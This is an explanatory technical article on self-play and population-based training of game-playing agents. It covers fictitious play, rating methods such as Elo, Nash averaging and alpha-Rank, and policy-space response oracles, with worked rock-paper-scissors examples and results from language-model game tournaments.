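# Self-play tournaments among many AI agents and the distillation of their strategies into one

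## Games, self-play and why agents train against many opponents

Self-play trains an agent to play a game by matching it against itself, older copies of itself or other agents in training. Programs for Go, chess and poker have learned this way. Some developers train a population of variants at once. The variants play one another in a kind of ongoing tournament, and the developers use the results to choose which variants to pair in training, which to copy and which to drop. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, an agent for the video game StarCraft II, in such a population. To get a single agent, developers can then train one network to reproduce what the population has learned, a step called distillation.

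The training is usually reinforcement learning. Programmers supply a reward, a number that scores the outcome (say, 1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one), instead of writing out how the agent should behave. The agent's behaviour comes from its policy, a rule (usually a neural network or a program) that maps what the agent has observed to probabilities over its actions. The agent learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm changes the policy so that actions with good results become more likely. With one agent in a fixed environment, the aim is to get the most reward over time. With several agents the aim is less obvious, because the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and they are learning too. Ding points out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the aim may then have to be an equilibrium.

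Training a population of agents takes much more computing than training one agent against itself. Rock-paper-scissors is enough to show the reason for using a population and to define most of the terms.

### Rock-paper-scissors as a payoff table

The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
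| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The other player receives the same number with the sign reversed, which makes the game zero-sum. In a general-sum game the two payoffs need not cancel, so both players can gain or both can lose. The rows here are single moves, but "always play rock" is also a complete policy. Researchers draw up the same kind of table for trained networks, with the average result of every policy against every other, and call it a payoff table, an empirical game or a meta-game.

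A player can also randomise by using a mixture, a probability distribution over policies from which the player draws one for the whole match. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper beats rock and loses to scissors, for an average score of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, the policy with the highest average score against this opponent.

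The 0.25 is also the mixture's exploitability, which is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent can win against it. The value of the game is what each side gets when both play as well as possible, which is zero here. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. The even mixture, a third of each, has an exploitability of 0 because every reply to it has an average payoff of zero. When both players use the even mixture, neither gains by changing only its own strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

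An equilibrium of this kind is defensive and guarantees only a tie. Against the rock-heavy opponent, the even mixture still earns 0, while paper would earn 0.25. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) use the equilibrium mixture as a stand-in for the "best agent" in games that have no best agent. Most work on populations uses it in roughly the same way.

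### Training against the latest self

If an agent that always plays rock trains against a frozen copy of itself, it learns to play paper, which is the best response and beats the copy every time. If it then trains against a frozen copy of the paper player, it learns scissors. Training against a frozen copy of the scissors player brings it back to rock.

Each new version always beats the one before it, but exploitability stays at 1 throughout, and the third update restores the original agent. A perfect win rate against the previous version therefore doesn't show that the agent is improving. Policies that beat one another in a circle like this form a cycle, and a game that contains cycles is non-transitive.

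Self-play against the latest version relies on the assumption, as Balduzzi and colleagues put it, that local improvements add up to global ones, so an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. This is true in a transitive game, where each policy *v* has a rating *f*(*v*) and its result against *w* is *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). Anything that improves the agent against one opponent then improves it against all of them. If the odds of winning flatten out as the gap in ratings grows, the latest version is also a very good opponent, because an agent learns almost nothing from beating a much weaker one. Self-play has worked well in chess and Go, but it fails in games where strategies beat one another in cycles.

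### Fictitious play

One remedy predates the problem's appearance in machine learning. In *Notes on the Solution of Linear Systems Involving Inequalities*, Brown (1949) sought a way to solve large games on early computers with little computation. He imagined two statisticians who know no game theory and repeatedly play the same game against each other, each choosing whatever is best against the opponent's plays to date. Brown published the method in 1951 under the name fictitious play. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past plays, whereas in the procedure above each player responds to the latest move.

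Suppose both players open with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They will then always make the same choice, so one tally of past moves serves for both. Paper is the best response after the first rock, and still is after one rock and one paper. An agent training only against its latest self would already have switched to scissors by then. These players switch when the tally reaches one rock and three papers. They play scissors for five rounds, then rock for seven, then paper for nine.

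| Rounds played | Rocks, papers, scissors so far | Next choice | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | paper | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | scissors | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1, 3, 5 | rock | 0.22 |
| 16 | 8, 3, 5 | paper | 0.19 |
| 25 | 8, 12, 5 | scissors | 0.16 |
| 100 | 40, 27, 33 | paper | 0.07 |

The players never stop cycling, and their runs get longer and longer, but the average of their policies improves. Someone who stops at round 100 and keeps only the latest policy gets pure rock, which is as exploitable as it was in round 1. To benefit from the improvement, one has to store the earlier policies and play the mixture of them, or distil that mixture into one network.

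With neural networks, fictitious play becomes a rule for choosing opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the learner plays each of its checkpoints (frozen copies saved during training) with equal probability. An intermediate version samples only from the more recent checkpoints.

Brown conjectured that fictitious play converges, and Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that it does in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her proof is by induction on the size of the payoff table. She divides the play into long blocks of equal length. If every row and column is a best response at some point in a block, no option's accumulated payoff can be far from the others, which limits the total that the players could still gain by responding better. If some row or column is never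 a best response during a block, that block is fictitious play on a smaller table, where the theorem already holds, so it adds very little to the total. The possible gain per round therefore goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

Brown guessed that the error in fictitious play shrinks like 1/*t* after *t* rounds, whatever the size of the table. Robinson's argument gives only *t* to the power −1/(*m*+*n*−2) for *m* rows and *n* columns. With ten of each, halving that bound takes 2<sup>18</sup>, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate, 1/√*t*, which is about what the rock-paper-scissors table shows. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists a generalised rock-paper-scissors among the games for which Karlin was right. But Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted the general conjecture, even for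 play in which no ties occur, and *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) contains a proof that the exponent of *t* can be arbitrarily close to zero. Convergence is guaranteed, but it may be too slow to be of much practical use in a large game, which is one reason to look for better ways of weighting past opponents than treating them equally.

The guarantee also covers only zero-sum games. In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), Shapley gave a general-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which each player has three options. The first player earns 1 when the two choices match, the second earns 1 when its choice is one step after the first player's in a fixed cycle, and all other payoffs are 0. Under fictitious play the pair moves through six combinations in a fixed order, and in the long term each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before it. The latest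 few runs therefore always dominate the average, so the average also keeps cycling and never approaches the equilibrium. Shapley thought this happens only in games with elements of both coordination and competition, and many situations outside board games have both.

### Skill and cycles in real games

Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic and involves no skill, so it is a poor model of chess, where a grandmaster beats a beginner whatever their styles. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game can be split into a transitive part, where results are differences in ratings, and a cyclic part, where each policy's wins and losses against the whole field cancel out. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. The theorem doesn't establish at which skill levels the cycles occur, which matters a good deal for training.

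In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) compared the structure of games to an upright spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of cycles at that level of skill. The top is narrow at the bottom, widest around the middle and narrow again towards the tip. Intuitively, there are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to nearly everybody, but many ways to be mediocre, each with weaknesses that another mediocre style can exploit. They proved that a wide class of games has this shape. The proof relies on the games unfolding over time, because an opponent's early moves reveal its style while there is still time to respond, so there can be policies that beat one style and lose to another.

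"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also reports experiments on payoff tables, with about 1,000 agents sampled per game and populations of different sizes. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training converged in almost all experiments. This fits the spinning-top model, in which a population must be large enough to cover the styles at the widest skill level it has to pass through. If it covers only some of them, a new agent can beat the whole population and still be no better overall. At higher skill levels, fewer opponents are enough.

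Records of human play fit this picture reasonably well. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used games from two online chess servers, Lichess and FICS, and counted the three-way cycles that pass through each strategy. Cycles were again most common at middle skill levels, and a population of 50 was enough to cover the strategies at any one level. *JiangJun* (2023) made a similar count from more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found most of the cycles among players with average win rates between 0.4 and 0.6. However, sampling error alone can produce false cycles among players of nearly equal strength.

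Splitting a game into transitive and cyclic parts can produce a cyclic part even when the game has no cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90% of the time. If results are measured as the probability of winning minus one half, every gap is 0.4, but additive ratings would require the gap between A and C to be 0.8. The decomposition makes up the difference with a small, fictitious rock-paper-scissors cycle among the three. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) makes the related point that Elo, the chess rating system, fails to recover the ranking component of some very simple transitive games. A large cyclic part is therefore weak evidence that training will go in circles. Counts of actual cycles, as in the chess study, are better evidence.

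Some games don't fit the spinning-top shape. Czarnecki and colleagues name Colonel Blotto as an exception. In this game, two players divide limited forces among several battlefields, and any division loses to some other division. Such a game has no narrow tip to reach, so an agent still needs varied opponents however strong it becomes.

### From tournament to single agent

Zhang and colleagues describe most self-play methods as one loop: developers train a policy, add it to the population, evaluate every policy in it, and choose opponents again. The steps below add a beginning and an end to this loop.

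1. **Create variants.** Developers start policies from different random weights or settings, or save checkpoints of one policy as it trains.
2. **Play them against one another.** The average results fill in the payoff table.
3. **Choose opponents from the results.** A rule turns the table into probabilities of meeting each opponent. Fictitious play ignores the results and weights all past policies equally; policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, computes a mixture from the table, often its Nash equilibrium.
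4. **Train.** Each learner moves towards a best response to the opponents it draws. Reinforcement learning finds this only approximately. The new policy joins the population, and the loop returns to the matches.
5. **Distil.** A student network learns to reproduce the action probabilities of one or more policies from the population.
6. **Test.** The distilled agent plays opponents from outside the population, ideally including some that other developers trained specifically to beat it.

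The last step uses outside opponents because a payoff table covers only the policies that someone has already found. If a population contains only rock and paper, paper will look like the best agent in the game according to its table, and more matches between the two won't correct that.

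## Running a tournament and rating the agents in it

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran forerunners of today's agent tournaments and published the results in 1980 in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. Axelrod collected 14 programs, added one that moved at random, and had every program play 200 rounds against every other and against a copy of itself. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, got the highest average score. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats its opponent's previous move.

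In a match, tit for tat either ties its opponent or finishes exactly five points behind. It won the first tournament because it cooperated profitably with many of the other entrants, so its success depended partly on which programs were entered. It also won the second tournament, which had 62 entrants. Axelrod worked out that a more forgiving program, tit for two tats, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th because some of the newer programs exploited its leniency.

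Three programs are enough to reproduce the effect. If Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat play under the rules of the first tournament, Always Defect wins with 1,404 points to Tit for Tat's 1,399. If a second copy of Tit for Tat enters, each copy scores 1,999 and Always Defect scores 1,608.

### From matches to a payoff table

In a round robin like Axelrod's, every agent plays every other. Ten agents make 45 pairings, and 39 agents make 741. Each pairing needs many games because its entry in the payoff table is only an estimate. When two evenly matched agents play 40 games, chance alone can easily put the win rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

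In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had each pair of language models play 40 games of chess in a tournament on Kaggle, Google's data-science platform. Poker involves much more luck, so they had each pair play 20,000 hands. They also dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped, so that each model played both sides of the same deals.

False cycles are common among evenly matched agents. If chance decides each pairing among three of them, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such trios will look like rock-paper-scissors.

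Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how many games are enough to get every comparison right. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, playing more than 8 ln(2*SK*/*δ*)/*Δ*² games for each combination of policies is enough, where *S* is the number of combinations, *K* the number of players, *δ* the acceptable chance of any mistake, and *Δ* the smallest difference between two policies' payoffs against the same opponent. For ten agents in a two-player game, with a smallest difference of five percentage points in win rate and a 5% chance of a mistake, the formula gives about 7,200 games per combination, and halving the difference quadruples that number.

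This guarantee covers the worst case, and most comparisons need far fewer games. Rowland and colleagues also proposed adaptive sampling, which stops a comparison once the two confidence intervals no longer overlap. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues now run Game Arena in a similar way, as described in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026). Their scheduler fits a rating to each model and starts to cut a pair's remaining games once there is more than 95% confidence about which of the two is stronger. Across 39 models and ten games, this took 147,015 matches instead of 384,200 and cost $1.4 million instead of $3.8 million. In a replay of a complete chess round robin among 18 models, the scheduler needed 24% of the matches to recover almost the same ranking.

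The saving can leave cycles undetected. The scheduler computes its confidence from a model with a single rating per agent, so wins by A over B and by B over C also count as evidence that A is stronger than C. The scheduler may then cut short the matches between A and C that would reveal a cycle.

### Elo ratings

Elo gives each agent a single number *R* and predicts results from differences between ratings:

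P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

P, A's predicted chance of winning, is 50% when the ratings are equal and 91% when A leads by 400 points. After a match, A's rating changes by *k*(*S* − P), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *k* is usually 16 or 32. A therefore gains 8 or 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent. Organisers who already have all the results can instead fit every rating at once with the Bradley–Terry model. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* uses this method, as does *The Token Games* (2026), a tournament in which language models duel with puzzles.

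In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved that Elo ratings settle where each agent's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, so who beat whom makes no difference beyond those totals. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Every agent wins 90% of its games against one opponent and 10% against the other, so all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

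Now enter B three times, with copies of B splitting their games evenly.

| Agent | Average win rate, one of each | Elo, one of each | Average win rate, three Bs | Elo, three Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 70% | +120 |
| B (each copy) | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 30% | −120 |

A leads only because the tournament includes so many copies of the opponent it beats. Elo now predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but C actually beats A 90% of the time. Near-copies are common in training populations because checkpoints saved close together play similarly. A developer who uses Elo to decide which agents to copy may therefore copy agents that specialize in beating whichever opponents are overrepresented.

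Both problems occur outside toy examples. In the Game Arena poker tournament, Grok 4 came third in average winnings although it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. Much of its average came from large wins in a few favourable pairings, including a 90% win rate against GPT-5 mini, the weakest entrant. Balduzzi and colleagues studied a cycle among two versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The researchers predicted all three favourites correctly by giving each agent two extra numbers, *x* and *y*, and adding *x*<sub>A</sub>*y*<sub>B</sub> − *y*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>B</sub> to the rating difference. This term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at the same time.

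Elo is still hard to beat when cycles are weak. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares methods that choose which results to collect next, and Plomecka and colleagues note that Elo was a reliable baseline in its experiments.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to keep copies of an agent from distorting the ratings. The method treats the payoff table as a game in which two imaginary players each pick an agent. A player's payoff is the logarithm of the odds that their agent wins, which is about 2.2 for a 90% favourite. The method finds the Nash equilibrium of this game, choosing the one that spreads probability most evenly across agents if there are several, and rates each agent by its average payoff against the equilibrium mixture.

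With one each of A, B and C, the mixture gives each agent a weight of one third, and every agent scores 0. With three Bs, B's third is split equally among the copies, so each has a weight of one ninth, and every agent still scores 0. Adding copies never changes a rating, so nobody has to decide which agents are redundant.

The mixture is easy to compute for two-player zero-sum games, but the method doesn't extend directly to other games, which may have many equilibria and no obvious way to choose between them. Small changes in the payoffs can also change the mixture sharply. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples with three agents, a tiny change moves it from equal weight on two agents to all the weight on one. When the payoffs are estimated, this makes the mixture an unreliable basis for deciding which agents to keep.

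All agents in the mixture also tie for first place. This is reasonable when agents beat each other in a cycle, but it doesn't help someone who has to pick one. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, with the games as the opposing side, human players tied with the best programs because the equilibrium put its weight on games that were hard for the programs. Whether that corrects a biased set of games or merely overweights a few hard ones is debatable. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives more counter-intuitive results of ignoring copied tasks.

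In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended copy-proof rating to games with any number of players and any payoffs. They replaced the Nash equilibrium with a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of strategies for all the players, and no player expects to gain by ignoring the draw and committing to one fixed strategy. A strategy's rating is the expected gain from committing to it, which is never above zero. To get a single set of ratings, the method minimizes the largest of these gains, then the next largest, and so on.

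Marris and colleagues also tested using ratings to decide which policies stay in a population. They started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random policies. In a zero-sum game, the population moved closer to equilibrium with either average payoffs or deviation ratings. In a general-sum game, it did so only with deviation ratings.

### α-Rank

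Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, dropped equilibrium altogether and borrowed a model from evolutionary biology. In a two-player game where both sides have the same options, the model has a group of *m* individuals who all play one policy, until one of them switches to another at random. The newcomer's policy either spreads to the whole group or dies out. If the newcomer's payoff is higher by *d*, its policy takes over with probability

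(1 − e<sup>−*αd*</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−*mαd*</sup>)

and if the payoffs are equal, with probability 1/*m*. The parameter *α* sets how strongly selection favours the better policy. When *α* is large, a better policy almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does.

These probabilities describe a random walk from policy to policy. α-Rank computes the long-run share of time the walk spends at each policy and ranks the policies by that share. In rock-paper-scissors, each policy gets a third of the time. If one agent dominates the field, the walk spends nearly all its time at that agent's policy.

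α-Rank also works with many players and general-sum payoffs, and it never has to choose between equilibria. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used it to rank 16 algorithms within each game, and then combined the rankings across games as if they were ballots. But the walk needs a payoff for every combination of policies, and with ten policies for each of four players there are 10,000 combinations. Someone also has to choose *α*, usually by raising it until the ranking stops changing. At very high values only the direction of each result counts, so a 51% win rate has the same effect as 99%, and a small sampling error can reverse a step in the walk.

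Copies affect it too. With three Bs in the field above and a large *α*, the walk leaves C three times as quickly, because any of the three copies can replace C. The walk spends about 43% of its time at A, and about 14% at C and at each copy of B. A ranks first, as it does under Elo.

### What a language-model leaderboard measures

All these methods rely on wins reflecting good play. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which they often didn't. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 language-model agents for four games: Colonel Blotto, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the word game Codenames, and Secret Mafia, in which a hidden minority tries to avoid detection. The organisers rated the agents with TrueSkill, which estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. In the final stage, they required at least 50 games per agent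 in Secret Mafia and 30 in each of the other games.

Half of the Secret Mafia games in that stage contained at least one rule error, such as an invalid move. The top agent among the smaller models made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129 of them. Some of these errors ended the game immediately, on average before the third turn, when a game should have lasted eight to twelve. More games would have reduced the uncertainty in the ratings but not fixed this problem, because the ratings partly measured which agents had avoided breaking the rules when others broke them. Colonel Blotto had errors in 8.5% of games. The prisoner's dilemma had none, but only because the software replaced invalid moves with cooperation.

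When more than about 30% of games contain errors and aborted games typically end before half their expected length, the organisers suggest reading a leaderboard as a measure of robustness to opponents' failures. They also released a fixed set of strong, reliable agents with frozen ratings, so that later entrants face the same field.

A combined leaderboard also has the problem of merging different skills into one rating. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Plomecka and colleagues' table of 39 models by 63 points, which corresponds to beating the second-placed model about 59% of the time. That figure depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model's strength across ten games. In the earlier Game Arena tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best at chess but lost money at poker, which GPT-5.2 won.

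### Average score, worst case and whole populations

In the field with three Bs, A has the best average, 70%, but wins only 10% of its games against C. A player who picks A, B or C at random before each match wins 50% against every opponent in the field. A is the better choice if future opponents will resemble the field, but picking at random is safer if an opponent can study the player's policy before choosing its own.

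The same reasoning applies to whole populations. In their 2019 paper on open-ended learning, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues defined relative population performance as the value of the game in which each side picks the best mixture from its own population. If one side has rock and paper and the other has rock and scissors, the first side does best by playing rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third. It averages 1/3 whatever the other side does, so its relative population performance is 1/3. Adding a weak policy or a copy to a population can't lower this number, but it can easily lower the population's average score. A population of near-identical strong agents may have an excellent average and still do badly by this measure if the other side has a policy that beats them all.

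Even so, the number only compares two known populations. Exploitability also covers opponents that nobody has trained yet, but the exact best response can't be computed in a large game, so developers train an attacker and measure how much it wins. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that this gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a policy may survive the attack either because it is sound or because the attacker is weak.

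## Training each new agent against a mixture of earlier ones

An attacker that beats a population's best mixture exposes a weakness, and adding the attacker to the population is a natural way to repair it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) alternates between finding such an attacker and adding it. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, developed PSRO from double oracle, an algorithm that McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003. PSRO replaces the exact best responses that double oracle needs with policies trained by reinforcement learning, so it can handle much larger games.

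PSRO starts with one policy per player, usually one that moves at random. The policies play one another, and their average results fill in the payoff table. A meta-strategy solver uses the table to compute a mixture of policies for each player, most often the table's Nash equilibrium. Each player then trains a new policy against the other player's mixture. For each training match, the algorithm draws one opponent from the mixture and keeps it frozen. The learner therefore faces a fixed environment, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train it. The new policy joins the population and plays the existing policies, which completes the table for the next round. The loop ends when no new policy gains anything against the current mixture or, more often, when the budget runs out.

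In a symmetric game, one population can serve both players. Take rock-paper-scissors, but let rock beat scissors for 2 points while every other win still scores 1. Starting from rock alone, PSRO with a Nash solver goes through these stages:

| Population | Nash mixture | Loss to a best response | Policy added next |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | all rock | 1 | paper |
| rock, paper | all paper | 1 | scissors |
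| rock, paper, scissors | 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper, 1/4 scissors | 0 | none |

Adding the second policy brings no improvement. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the smaller table is pure paper, which loses to scissors every time. Against the final mixture, rock earns 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0, paper earns 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and scissors earns 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 = 0, so no reply gains anything. The weights also matter, because a player who picks each of the three policies a third of the time still loses an average of 1/3 of a point per match to rock.

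### The choice of solver

Several older methods are PSRO with a particular solver. In the table below, *K* opponents are frozen and one more is still in training. The weights are listed from the oldest policy to the newest.

| Weights on the opponents | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| 0, …, 0, 1 | plain self-play, with each learner facing the other's current policy |
| 0, …, 1, 0 | training against the latest frozen copy |
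| 1/*K*, …, 1/*K*, 0 | fictitious play |
| Nash equilibrium of the frozen policies, then 0 | double oracle |

Training against the latest frozen copy also cycles in the weighted game. The uniform solver progresses, but slowly. Starting from rock, it adds paper at least three times before it adds scissors, because scissors loses 2 points to the original rock. The Nash solver gives rock no weight once paper is added, so it adds scissors in the second round.

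Dropping policies so quickly means that a new policy gets no practice against opponents with zero weight and may play badly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tried solvers that guarantee every policy a minimum share of the matches. One, projected replicator dynamics, raises the weights of policies that score above the mixture's average and lowers the weights of the others, but never below the minimum. A version of it gave the least exploitable results in their experiments on Leduc poker, a simplified poker with six cards. Researchers have since had language models write new solvers.

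### What the method guarantees

Double oracle always reaches a Nash equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game if the best responses and payoffs are exact. The current mixture is an equilibrium of the payoff table, so any policy that gains against it must be new to the population. Each round therefore either adds a new policy or ends the search, and the search must end because a finite game has only finitely many deterministic policies. When it ends, no policy can gain against the mixture, so the mixture is also an equilibrium of the full game.

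Bighashdel and colleagues explain that PSRO with a Nash solver converges even without exact best responses, given enough rounds, as long as training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists.

Double oracle can take a very large number of rounds to reach an equilibrium. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) uses a game in which two players each name a whole number up to some limit. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the highest number allowed. But the best response to a number is the next one up, so the highest number double oracle has found rises by at most one per round. If the players write their numbers as 20 binary digits, the rules are still short, but there are about a million policies. From random starting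 policies, double oracle then needs hundreds of thousands of rounds on average.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved a more general limit in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. For any solver that uses only the payoff table, including Nash, uniform and α-Rank, there are games of every size in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every policy. The table contains no information about policies outside the population, so an adversary can design a game in which PSRO adds the useful ones last. A solver with access to the full game could reach an equilibrium in some of these games within a few rounds, but nobody has that access in a large game.

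Such games are designed to defeat a particular solver, and ordinary games are easier to solve. Zhang and Sandholm note that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough to reach strong play, even in games far too large to enumerate.

### Problems in practice

Because trained best responses are only approximate, PSRO can stop at a mixture that a better attacker would beat. Bighashdel and colleagues use the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a mixture that no attacker within a given budget has beaten.

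Training is also wasteful because each new policy has to relearn the basics of the game from scratch. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a parallel version, called deep cognitive hierarchies, which fixes the number of policies in advance and arranges them in levels. All levels train at once, each against the policies up to its own level. The copies they train against are slightly out of date, so this version is faster but somewhat less accurate. A later method, NeuPL, stores the whole population in one network, so new policies can reuse earlier skills.

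With *K* policies per player, the payoff table has *K*² entries, and adding a policy to each side creates 2*K* + 1 more. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used 3,000 games for each new entry in both Leduc poker and the card game Goofspiel. At that rate, a table with 100 policies per side would take 30 million games. The paper doesn't count these games as part of PSRO's experience, so its comparisons with methods that need no table understate how much experience PSRO needs.

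PSRO also randomises only once per match, when it draws the policy it will play throughout. Lanctot and colleagues compared it on Leduc poker with neural fictitious self-play, in which a network learns the average of past play at each decision. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first but levelled off at a higher value. They think the fictitious-play network learned more accurate probabilities for decisions late in a hand, where accuracy matters most in poker. But PSRO did better against fixed opponents, probably because its policies had trained to exploit others' mistakes. Simpler forms of self-play have since been competitive with PSRO in other tests.

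### Why exploitability can rise, and anytime PSRO

Adding a policy to the population can make the resulting mixture more exploitable. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a game with three policies. B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2 points, and A ties with C. If the population contains only A, a best response wins 1 point. Once B joins, the Nash mixture is pure B, and a best response wins 2. Only when C joins does this fall to 0. (The paper adds up both players' losses, so its figures are twice as high.) In a ten-policy version, exploitability rises in every round except the last.

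This matters mainly because, in large games, developers nearly always stop PSRO before it finishes. In a game with continuous actions, McAleer and colleagues found that PSRO's exploitability rose many times and took about 5 million games to return to the level of a randomly initialised policy.

In the three-policy example, a mixture of A and B can do much better than pure B. Playing A two-thirds of the time and B one-third limits the loss to 2/3 of a point, whether the opponent replies with B or C. The Nash solver doesn't find this mixture because C isn't in the table yet. Similarly, in the weighted game, a player who plays rock a quarter of the time and paper otherwise loses at most 1/4, while one who always plays paper can lose 1.

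Anytime PSRO searches for this least exploitable mixture. In effect, it solves a game in which one player may use only mixtures of its population and the opponent may use any policy. An attacker trains continuously against the current mixture, and after every few updates the algorithm shifts weight towards the policies that have done best against the attacker. One common rule makes each policy's weight proportional to e<sup>*ηS*</sup>, where *S* is the policy's total payoff so far and *η* sets how fast the weights change. The algorithm doesn't need a payoff table. At the end of the round, the algorithm adds the attacker to the opponent's population.

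If the attacker is always an exact best response and each lopsided game is solved to within *ε*, exploitability never rises by more than 2*ε* from one round to the next, because a larger population can still play every mixture available to the smaller one. This guarantee doesn't hold when the attacker is trained by reinforcement learning. In the continuous-action game, anytime PSRO's exploitability rarely rose and was always below PSRO's. In Leduc poker, anytime PSRO did about as well as PSRO, with a smoother curve, and in Goofspiel it did better.

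The method can also get stuck. Against the mixture of 1/4 rock and 3/4 paper, paper and scissors each win 1/4, so both are best responses. Paper is already in the population, so adding it again changes nothing. The exact algorithm therefore has to pick a best response that is new, which is hard to ensure when a neural network learns the response.

Bighashdel and colleagues also report an objection, made in earlier work, to the main argument for anytime PSRO. The least exploitable mixture never becomes more exploitable as the population grows, whichever solver chose the training opponents. A developer could therefore train with ordinary PSRO and look for that mixture only at the end. Its steady improvement is a good reason to use it in play, but doesn't show that new policies should train against it.

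McAleer and colleagues tested an alternative that takes little compute, in which PSRO keeps the least exploitable Nash mixture it has found so far. This did slightly worse than anytime PSRO. But the best Nash mixture from past rounds may still be much worse than the best mixture the population could play, so the test doesn't settle the question. A fairer test would score every population by its least exploitable mixture.

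### A comparison on Goofspiel

Zhang and colleagues did that in 2026 with 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which two players with identical hands bid their cards for a series of prizes. They gave every method the same number of training steps. The figures are estimates of how much each population's safest mixture loses to a strong attacker, averaged over four runs.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
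|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| PSRO, uniform | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, Nash | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO, α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

Anytime PSRO had a clear lead over PSRO with Nash early on, but by the end the two differed by far less than the variation between runs. This partly supports the objection, since training against the safest mixture produced better populations only if training stopped early. Projected replicator dynamics came last, although a version of it had done best in the 2017 Leduc experiments, so the ranking of solvers probably depends a lot on the game.

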